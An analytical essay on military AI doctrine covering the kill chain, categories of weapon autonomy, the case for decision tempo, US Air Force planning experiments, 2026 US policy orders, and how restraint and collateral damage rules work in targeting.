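# Combining speed, restraint and accountability in military AI doctrine

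## What doctrine is and where AI enters the use of force

Military doctrine is the body of official principles by which armed forces train and fight. It covers how to defend a port or run an air campaign and, increasingly, how to use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and attack targets. Armed forces mainly want AI to give them tempo, the ability to decide and act faster than the opponent. They also promise restraint and accountability. Restraint means using no more force than the purpose requires, even where the law would allow more. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain each decision and can face consequences for it. People disagree about whether one doctrine can deliver all three, partly because officials, companies and journalists use some terms loosely.

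### Doctrine, law, policy, rules of engagement and orders

Military organisations differ in how binding they consider their doctrine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) describes the ministry's doctrine as authoritative but requiring judgement in its application. The U.S. Air Force's *A Primer on Doctrine* calls doctrine "official advice" that recommends courses of action without mandating them. American joint doctrine, which covers forces from several services fighting together, is a little firmer, in that commanders follow it unless they judge the circumstances exceptional.

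Four other kinds of instrument surround doctrine, and they differ in who writes them and how tightly they bind.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | States, through treaties and long-standing custom | Binds all sides in a conflict; serious breaches are crimes |
| Policy directive | Political leaders and the defence ministry | Mandatory inside the ministry and the forces until leaders change or waive it |
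| Doctrine | Military staffs, with the approval of service chiefs | Authoritative guidance; a commander may depart from it for good reason |
| Rules of engagement | Usually military lawyers, for commanders and political leaders to approve | Mandatory for a given operation |
| Order | A superior, for named subordinates | Mandatory unless unlawful |

Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons, and they can override doctrine. In the Air Force's example, air doctrine may favour using long-range sensors to shoot at an enemy aircraft from beyond visual range. Political leaders who worry about hitting a friendly or civilian aircraft may use the rules of engagement to require that the pilot see the target first. The pilot gives up some of the advantage of the long-range missile.

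Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that rules of engagement could also limit an AI system by confining it to a geographical zone or a list of tasks, setting time checks, and requiring it to flag anything unexpected. Doctrine, on this account, is more general and sets out which tasks a force will give to machines and how its people should deal with them. Much of what people call AI doctrine is policy. When Vestner surveyed the field, the only publicly available document labelled as doctrine that addressed autonomy in military systems was a British publication on unmanned aircraft.

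The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The deputy secretary of defense, a civilian, approved it. It makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, responsible for publishing joint doctrine to match, and it requires everyone who uses the weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

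Policy can change quickly. *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The definitions below come from the 2023 text. Doctrine is supposed to change more slowly than policy because it rests on what has worked in practice. Where experience is thin, as it is with AI, staffs have to rely on exercises and wargames, and they can get things badly wrong. The Air Force cites its own predecessor, the Army Air Corps, which built a doctrine of daylight precision bombing before its bombers could hit targets precisely or survive their missions.

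### The kill chain, step by step

American officers divide an attack into six steps, together called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a hypothetical case that illustrates each step, a truck carrying a rocket launcher has been shelling a town. It drives out of cover, fires, and is back in hiding about ten minutes later. The force defending the town wants to destroy it.

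Finding the launcher means noticing something that might be it. Drones and satellites send back more pictures than analysts can look at, so image-recognition software sifts them and flags a long vehicle parked behind a barn. By then people have already made several decisions, including what the software should search for, where it should search, and how strong a match must be to trigger an alert.

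Fixing a target means establishing exactly what and where it is. Software can compare the picture with the radar trace of the last rocket and work out coordinates. An analyst decides whether the evidence is good enough, since a lorry loaded with irrigation pipe can look much like a rocket launcher from above.

The truck now moves off down a lane, and the force has to track it. Software can keep a camera on it and predict where it will come out from under the trees. Gaps in the camera's view are harder to handle. If the truck disappears into a shed for ninety seconds and a similar truck drives out, somebody has to decide whether to treat it as the same one.

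The launcher stops beside a farmhouse. The next step, confusingly called "target", is deciding whether to attack it, with what, and when. Software can rank the launcher against other targets, check its location against a list of protected sites, propose a missile and estimate how far the fragments will fly. The commander, often with a legal adviser at hand, decides whether the strike is lawful, whether the rules of engagement permit it, and whether it is worth doing.

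Engaging a target means carrying out the attack. An operator releases the missile, and software steers it and may also choose the exact moment to fire. With some weapons, the operator can still abort the attack after launch if a child appears, but with others nobody can intervene.

Last, the force assesses the result. Software compares images from before and after the strike. People judge whether the launcher is out of action, whether to fire again, whether the blast hurt anyone in the house, and whether any harm calls for an inquiry.

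Software can therefore do much of the work at every step, and this is already happening in practice. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, AI in the war in Iran automates or advises on parts of the chain before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon.

### Three legal duties in an attack

The legal adviser's questions at the target step come mostly from three duties in the law of war. States wrote them into a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core duties as customary law.

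Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. An attacker may aim at the launcher, which is a military object, but not at the farmhouse, which is a home as far as anyone knows.

Under the rule of proportionality, an otherwise lawful attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect the harm to nearby civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law has no formula for this comparison. The commander has to judge beforehand, on the information reasonably available, whether two deaths in the farmhouse would be excessive compared with the advantage of stopping a launcher that is shelling a town.

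Precautions are the practical steps that put the other duties into effect. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a moment that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the strike if the facts turn out to be different. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the time available. Software that can count the people around a farmhouse in five seconds may make feasible a check that used to take too long, but a commander who uses it to cut the whole decision from ten minutes to one may no longer have time for other checks.

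Opinions differ on how much of this legal reasoning a machine could take over. Vestner thinks that working out which rule applies in which situation is not especially complicated, and that software might help with it. He is wary of handing over the value judgments within the rules, such as what counts as excessive.

### From decision support to autonomous weapons

A decision-support system, such as the American military's AI targeting system Maven, sorts information or recommends targets and actions, while a human formally decides. The system itself does not fire weapons. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so on a plain reading it does not cover a stand-alone program that only recommends targets, even if those recommendations strongly influence who is killed. In June 2026, according to DefenseScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego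 asked the Pentagon how the rewritten directive would guard against the risks of using AI targeting recommendations, as well as the risks of the weapons themselves.

The human's formal role may give them little control in practice. Staff may lack the time to examine a recommendation or the means to understand how the software reached it. If they act on it anyway, Vestner observes, the system is in effect giving orders to people, which no armed force would knowingly accept.

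The other categories are weapons, and the Department of Defense sorts them by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that dives onto its target and explodes. In earlier versions a human piloted it and picked the target, and onboard guidance could finish the pursuit if the radio link failed. As long as the operator selects the target, a semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

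Even that is less clear than it sounds, because the operator may select a group. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific group, while "any tank of this model" does not. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, as tanks under attack can be expected to do. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If they do, and hit something unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

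An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, can work this way. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a human normally controls the gun directly, but the operator switches it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can follow. The Navy has had Phalanx since 1980 and recently relied on it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

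The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." This formally includes supervised weapons like Phalanx, which pick their own targets even though an operator can stop them. The clearest unsupervised example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars on its own from the early 1990s. A newer example is the V2U, which Russia sent into action in February 2025 and which, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can choose and attack targets without an operator.

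A weapon's category of autonomy depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack. That makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, and a change of procedure could move it to another category without any visible change to the aircraft. This also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether a person or the weapon chose a target. Analysts still disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones picked their own targets in Libya's civil war. A 2021 United Nations report led some to conclude that they did, but the manufacturer denies it.

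### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the system. With the human out of the loop, the system proceeds alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is rough because an operator who selects a whole tank formation gives one approval for what may be a dozen engagements.

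Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would drop the phrase "human in the loop". It appears nowhere in the directive, an omission he says was intentional. He objects that the phrase suggests someone watches over each weapon until impact, which is not true even of many ordinary missiles. He imagines an air-to-air missile used where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for a target with image-recognition software and cannot be recalled. By the usual labels the human is out of the loop, even though two people made accountable decisions before the missile left the aircraft.

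Horowitz is right that the labels describe only one moment in a longer process. But moving the human decision earlier means making it with less information. A pilot who launches such a missile knows less about what it will hit than one who has already picked out a particular aircraft, and the same is true of the commander, who decided even earlier. How much that matters depends on what else is in the sky.

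The force defending the town has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Of its ten minutes, it might use three for another drone pass to see who is in the farmhouse, two for the legal adviser's questions, and one to record who approved the strike and why. That leaves four minutes for everything else. If they are not enough, the launcher gets away and shells the town again tomorrow. Software can shorten some of these checks, and a commander can drop others or complete them before the launcher appears. But because every check takes time, it is unclear whether a force can be fast, restrained and answerable at once.

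## Tempo and the case for speed

The force defending the town is short of time only because its enemy is quick. If the launcher's crew took an hour to pack up, the defenders could easily spare three minutes for another drone pass. Most arguments for AI in war start from tempo, a force's pace relative to its enemy's.

### Tempo and Boyd's loop

The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Warfighting*, the service's basic statement of how it fights, defines tempo as speed over time, or "the consistent ability to operate quickly". Speed matters only relative to the enemy's. *Being Faster*, a chapter of the Corps' tactics manual, illustrates this with the Falklands War of 1982. British troops crossed difficult ground in terrible weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs, and were slow by any ordinary standard. But the Argentine troops hardly moved after taking up their positions, so the British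 were still faster and kept the initiative throughout.

Tempo also includes timing. Troops who spring an ambush before the enemy has walked all the way into it waste it by acting too soon. The Marine Corps notes that defenders commonly counterattack too early and push the enemy back when they could have cut it off. No force can move at top speed for long, so fighting tends to alternate between bursts and pauses. The Marines also quote General George Patton, who distinguished speed from haste. A hasty commander sends troops in without reconnaissance or artillery support, so they finish late even though they started early.

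The best-known account of why tempo wins comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied battles in which small forces beat larger ones. Boyd described conflict as a race between repeating cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which officers now call the OODA loop. Each side observes the enemy, the surroundings and its own force, orients by forming a mental picture of the situation from those observations, decides on a plan, and acts to carry it out. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again.

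Suppose Blue completes a cycle every ten minutes and Red every fifteen. Red makes its second move at minute 30, based on what it saw at minute 15. But Blue moved at minute 20, so Red is reacting to a situation that no longer exists. After an hour, Blue has acted six times and Red four.

A fast loop does not require the fastest equipment. In the Korean War, the MiG-15 fighter climbed and accelerated better than the American F-86, but the F-86 could switch between manoeuvres more quickly, and its bubble canopy let the pilot see more. American pilots made a series of sudden changes to get ahead of their opponents, and the Marine Corps credits them with about ten kills for every loss.

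Officials also use "speed" in a different sense, for the pace at which a defence ministry buys, tests and issues new technology. A ministry could put the latest AI model on every officer's desk within a month and still have a brigade that takes two days to plan an attack, while a well-drilled staff with old radios might plan one in an hour.

### The argument for speed

The case for speed has no single author, but it generally runs like this:

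1. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. AI shortens the time it takes to decide.
3. Once it does, human approval is the bottleneck.
4. Rivals will not wait.

If all four premises hold, a force should shorten human approval as far as it can and perhaps drop it where the law allows. This conclusion follows even if the argument's advocates do not intend it. Few officials put it so bluntly, and the American officers who have tested AI planning tools insist that people will keep making the decisions.

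### Whether the faster side wins

According to the Marine Corps, whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains "a tremendous, often decisive advantage". Its evidence is mostly famous victories, though its examples of manoeuvre warfare, the style of fighting that relies most on speed and surprise, include the failed Allied landing at Anzio in 1944. It warns that manoeuvre, done badly, carries a greater risk of catastrophe than slow attrition, and it tells commanders not to rush a decision when time is not the limiting factor.

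Some Marines find even this too simple. The Marine Corps Association's *Adapt or Die* criticizes *Warfighting* for reducing time to frequency, or how often a force acts, and advising only that a force be faster than the enemy. That leaves out how long a war lasts, when opportunities arise and the order of events. The article cites Robert Leonhard's book *Fighting by Minutes* for the view that a slow rhythm can also be an advantage. Guerrillas, for example, often try to drag a war out until their stronger opponent gives up.

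The case for speed is strongest when there is little time to act. A force that catches a launcher in the open has minutes to strike it, and a ship's crew under missile attack has less. An ammunition depot dug into a hillside will still be there tomorrow. Speed also helps only if the force understands the situation correctly. If an analyst has mistaken a lorry full of irrigation pipe for a launcher, deciding faster leads the force to destroy the lorry sooner.

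### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The best public figures on how much time AI saves come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force ran three rounds in 2025 and says AI made planning seven times faster in the first round without adding mistakes.

Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account, describes the second round. Six companies and one in-house team watched crews work unaided, then built software to help crews choose the best available weapon for a target. They had two weeks. At the end, the organisers compared crews working alone with crews using the software. In the third round, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on fuller plans, such as a long-range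 strike or moving aircraft to another base. The second-round times below come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans usable |
| AI tools | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% usable for the best tool |

In the second round, the software was about 400 times faster per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters the figures, said that some of its plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and catching them takes expertise. Henley describes the software as about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be right, since people in a hurry also produce unworkable plans.

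The organisers had made the experiment hard for the humans, which may explain part of the gap between 97% and 48% in the third round. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real command networks are classified, everyone worked with unclassified imitations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it.

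The winning software also had a lot of help from its developers, who had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could process. The 97% is the best tool's score, and Henley gives no scores for the others. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a plan is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can execute.

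These are still large time savings, and AI models have improved a good deal since the autumn of 2025. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results from a bigger experiment in May 2026 also showed a significant acceleration in decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on a further round in which a Space Force officer led a crew alongside Air Force battle managers. The organisers concluded that both services face much the same problem of sorting masses of data under time pressure. It seems safe to accept that AI can shorten planning dramatically, at least when somebody has prepared the data.

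That condition is the main point of *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). The pair had already explored the idea in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises as data, prediction, judgment and action. Data describe the situation, prediction interprets them, and judgment determines what to do given one's goals and values. Machine learning makes prediction easier, so good data and clear judgment become more valuable, because a prediction is little use if the data are bad or nobody knows what the force is trying to achieve. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that businesses often have both, but armies at war may not.

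In the third DASH round, the organisers supplied the judgment, as a statement of the commander's intent, and the data, including the odds that a given missile would defeat a given target. In a real war, somebody has to write those 20 pages of guidance and data while the enemy's actions make them out of date.

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before today's language models. These models draft whole plans as well as making predictions, which makes the line between prediction and judgment less clear. But somebody still has to decide what the plan is for and what losses are acceptable.

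### When search gets faster, review becomes the delay

Imagine a force that needs 60 minutes to strike a target: 40 to search for it, 15 to review whether to attack it, and 5 to engage it. New software makes the search 20 times faster. Search now takes 2 minutes, and the whole process takes 2 + 15 + 5 = 22. The force is about 2.7 times faster overall, much less than 20, because the software did nothing for the other steps. Even an instant search would leave 20 minutes. (Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.)

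The whole process now takes 22 minutes instead of an hour, but the reviewers work as they did before and still need 15 minutes. Review's share of the total time has therefore risen from 25% to 68%. A commander who wants to go even faster will naturally look next at shortening review.

The pressure is worse when there are many targets. One review team can handle four targets an hour. At 40 minutes per target, a search team sends the reviewers three every two hours, so they are idle more than half the time. At 2 minutes per target, it sends them 30 an hour. The commander can then find seven more review teams, send fewer targets forward, let some go through unreviewed, or tell the reviewers to take two minutes each. In a large air campaign such as the one in Iran, this backlog may matter more than the delay to any one strike.

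Something similar could have happened in the second DASH round, where two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each solution would need two and a half hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem.

Human approval often does become the bottleneck, but a force does not necessarily have to give up human judgment to go faster, because review includes a lot besides judgment. Of the 15 minutes of review, perhaps 6 are spent waiting for the legal adviser to finish another case, 4 collecting images, and only 5 deciding whether the strike is lawful and worthwhile. A second adviser on duty and software to collect the images could cut review to 5 minutes and the whole process to 12.

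That would still be too slow for the launcher, which is back in hiding after ten minutes. The force could save the last two minutes by keeping a missile closer to the town or settling some questions before the launcher appears. If it can do neither, it has to either judge more hastily or let the launcher go. Speed and review do conflict in such cases, but for fewer targets than the simple argument implies.

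Jamming is a reason for autonomy separate from speed, because faster review would not restore a lost connection. In Ukraine both sides jam the signals between drones and their pilots, so manufacturers have added onboard guidance that can finish an attack after the connection drops. American planners also expect to lose contact. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy for running language models aboard warships and with Marine Corps units, where they would have to work without outside communications.

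### Whether rivals will wait

American officials mostly have China in mind as the rival. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that Chinese doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanization, informatization (using information technology for command and precision strikes) and finally "intelligentization", which is built around AI. Speed is only one part of that last phase. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists better information processing, rapid decisions with AI, swarms and attempts to influence directly how the enemy thinks among the features that Chinese researchers describe.

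According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, some Chinese military thinkers expect a "singularity" on the battlefield, when human cognition can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), an early study of Chinese military AI, takes its title from this idea.

CNA (2021), an American research organisation, found that only a minority of Chinese writers on the subject thought the speed and complexity of future war would lead machines to replace people completely. Most expected humans to remain in command, especially at the strategic level, and many seemed to draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Chinese theorists whom the think tank CSBA studied expected the crucial advantage to go to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation, which is similar to what the DASH organisers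 say.

This evidence is limited to what theorists wrote, much of it several years ago, and China's armed forces may do something else. CNA also found that most of the writers envisioned only limited human control over machines at the tactical level, which is where the launcher is. Still, the evidence gives little support to the idea that China has decided to remove people from command and that others must follow.

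Rivals are adopting AI, and that is a good reason to adopt it too. It is less clear that this justifies cutting human review, because tempo is relative. If both sides cut review from 15 minutes to 5 because each expects the other to do so, neither becomes faster than its opponent, and both probably make more mistakes. But if only one side keeps the longer review, it may lose the advantage. Each side's best choice depends on how it thinks the other reviews targets, and neither can easily observe this.

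### American orders to accelerate

In 2026 the US government turned the case for speed into a series of orders. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the Department of War (2026) asks its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The strategy does not define "alignment", a word AI researchers use for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

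The strategy is largely about the speed of adoption. Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release and has made this a main criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers", including some in testing and certification. The strategy also deals with tempo. One of its seven lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and all seven must report how quickly they deploy and how long their operational cycles take.

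Hegseth's main reason for speed is that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and the United States has a lead to protect. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth described barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as operational risks. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", and links the strategy partly to China's military build-up. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, describes a plausible way for the United States to leapfrog China by learning faster and replacing what does not work.

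Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for judging success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but the strategy is much more specific about speed. Participants in a Harvard debate, described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, worried that AI systems could outpace institutions' ability to govern them, and that a lead in technology might not become a military advantage.

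The sentence about imperfect alignment is hard to defend as a general rule. When an AI office assistant misreads an instruction, somebody loses an afternoon, but the same error in a targeting tool may kill people, which may well justify another month of tests. A rule listing which risks to accept in which systems would be more useful.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), extends the policy to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security establishment. Trump blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single suppliers, and says that competitors are deploying AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He also expects AI to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation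 of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. It orders the revision of Directive 3000.09 and requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can switch off or restrict a system the forces depend on.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. That is broadly right, although the memorandum also requires systems to be reliable and controllable and orders standard methods for testing them. Thorough testing seems hard to reconcile with the January strategy's 30-day target.

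The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible "at every level of command". The duties it lists under accountability concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but do not include explaining who approved a strike and why. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, dismisses even the civil liberties assurances as lip service.

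*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a memo of 5 November, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a Pentagon-led task force. He cited a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them.

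There is a good case for such a record, because the harm from refusing a request often goes unnoticed until a drone gets through, while the harm from a bad approval is easy to see. But recording only refusals creates a bias toward approval. An official who turns down a jammer because it might interfere with a nearby airport has to report a risk, while one who approves it without checking does not. Recording the risks of both choices would be fairer. The memo does keep legal reviews, which go through the task force to the department's lawyers.

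Hegseth's largest proposal is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. It would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January. Their reasons are as much about cost and numbers as about tempo. The command is supposed to build cheap drones at scale and win "the cost exchange", meaning it would make the enemy spend more on each engagement than the United States does.

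A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and the planners intend to discuss its powers with legislators by the end of December. They wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not pass a law, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might get the command started on time, but Congress would lose its best opportunity to set conditions before the command exists.

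## Restraint in the use of force

Hegseth's orders detail how quickly American forces should adopt AI, but give much less guidance on when those forces should hold their fire. American joint doctrine addresses this through the principle of restraint, which is newer than most of its other principles.

### A late addition to the principles of war

Generations of American officers learned nine principles of war: objective, offensive, mass, manoeuvre, economy of force, unity of command, security, surprise and simplicity. Restraint appeared in a separate manual on peacekeeping and other "military operations other than war". In 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff merged that manual into their main publication on operations, *Joint Publication 3-0*, and added restraint, perseverance and legitimacy to the nine principles. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publications Operations Series* page lists the current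 edition as *Joint Campaigns and Operations*. Restraint, like the rest of doctrine, guides commanders but is not binding on them.

In the 2006 edition, the purpose of restraint is to limit collateral damage and prevent the unnecessary use of force. A single act can have large political consequences, and excessive force reduces the legitimacy of the side that uses it and may increase the enemy's. Economy of force sounds similar, but it means using as little force as possible on secondary efforts to concentrate on the main one, so a commander could follow it perfectly and still destroy a village.

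### A lawful strike that a commander declines

Suppose a truck carrying a rocket launcher has stopped beside a farmhouse, with two people probably inside the house. The legal adviser concludes that a strike would be lawful, and the rules of engagement allow it. But the crew has just fired its last rocket, and a drone has twice followed the truck down the same empty road when it went to reload. The commander decides to wait and hit the truck on that road.

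The commander had permission to fire but showed restraint, judging that stopping the shelling did not require those two deaths. If a full load of rockets had been aimed at the town, the commander might have fired at once, and that could also have been consistent with restraint.

A lawyer might point out that the duty to take precautions already requires an attacker to wait when waiting has no disadvantage. Here, the truck might take a different road if the commander waits, and the law leaves the commander some freedom to refuse that risk. Restraint covers choices like this one, which remain after a lawyer has approved the attack.

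Hesitation is different. A hesitant commander wants to strike, cannot decide, and loses the launcher. In a case of inaction, nobody has even considered the question, perhaps because no one was watching the drone's camera. Someone who reviewed the footage would see a launcher driving away in all three cases. A force that wants to reward restraint therefore has to record why the commander did not fire. (Between nuclear powers, restraint is mostly about avoiding escalation, which raises other problems.)

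### How a force puts restraint into practice

Commanders cannot rely on everyone's good sense in every strike, so they use several controls, starting with the rules of engagement. These might require a crew to positively identify a launcher before firing, forbid air strikes on houses except in self-defence, or allow certain weapons only with a senior officer's approval.

Next, the staff check the no-strike list, a database of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites that the force must not attack. A separate restricted list holds legitimate targets with conditions attached, such as a bridge the force hopes to use soon. A hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from it, but someone has to determine that this has happened.

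The staff then estimate collateral damage using a five-level method, which the Joint Chiefs set out in a 2009 instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*. At the first level, the staff confirm that the target is valid and look for protected or civilian objects nearby. At the next three, they work out the area the strike would endanger, specifying the weapon, warhead, fuse and direction of attack in increasing detail. They can stop as soon as they find an option that leaves no civilian object in that area. If they find no such option, they go on to the fifth level and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure.

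This example of the last level uses invented figures. The farmhouse has 150 square metres of floor space, and the staff's tables give two people per 100 square metres at night, so the staff expect three people inside. A large bomb would put the whole house in the inner danger zone, where the staff count everyone as a casualty, so they would estimate three casualties. A small missile would put the house in the outer zone, where they count a quarter of the people as casualties, so they would estimate 0.75.

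This is a planning estimate and can be badly wrong. The Joint Chiefs warn that the method does not account for passing civilians or for secondary explosions, which matter a good deal when the target is a truck carrying rockets.

Finally, the estimate determines who may approve the strike. A local commander might approve a strike if the estimate is zero, a general if it is no more than three, and the defence secretary if it is higher. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon of the *New York Times* reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. The threshold did not work as a ban, though it may have discouraged officers from proposing other strikes.

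Approval levels also make strikes slower to authorize when they are expected to harm more civilians. If reaching the general takes six minutes and a local commander has only ten to act, the commander has a strong reason to look for a smaller missile that doesn't need the general's approval. Unfortunately, the commander also has a reason to understate the expected harm.

Software can encode parts of all four instruments.

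| Instrument | What software can do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Block a weapon outside a set area, period or class of target | Whether the people in view intend to attack |
| No-strike list | Check coordinates instantly and flag old entries | What belongs on the list and whether a site has lost its protection |
| Collateral damage estimate | Compare weapons and count people on video | Whether the assumptions hold today, when the farm may be hosting a wedding |
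| Approval levels | Send the request to the right officer and lock the weapon until the officer answers | Where to set the thresholds and whether a strike is worth the deaths |

Unlike tired people, software checks the list the same way at any hour. But it can check only against the data it has. An official told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* that American forces used long-outdated coordinates when they struck a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

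### What restraint cost in Afghanistan

Many soldiers believe that restraint makes a force less effective. The war in Afghanistan is the best test of this, because the American-led coalition sharply tightened its rules on using force halfway through and kept detailed records of the violence.

General Stanley McChrystal took command in June 2009 and issued a tactical directive early in July. He warned against "winning tactical victories" while suffering strategic defeats, meaning killing insurgents in ways that turned the population against the coalition. He permitted air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be only under narrow conditions, with an exception for troops who had no other way to defend themselves. In 2010 his headquarters considered honouring soldiers for "courageous restraint", or accepting danger to avoid harming civilians. Many troops and veterans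 hated the idea, and no medal was created.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths fell even though the coalition was growing and fighting more, but the directive was only one of several possible causes.

In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro studied how harm to civilians affected later violence. For Afghanistan, they used coalition records of insurgent attacks and of about 4,000 civilian casualties over 15 months from January 2009. Troops tend to harm more civilians where there is more fighting, so comparing violent districts with quiet ones would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched districts whose violence had followed similar trends and compared what happened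 after coalition forces harmed civilians in one but not the other.

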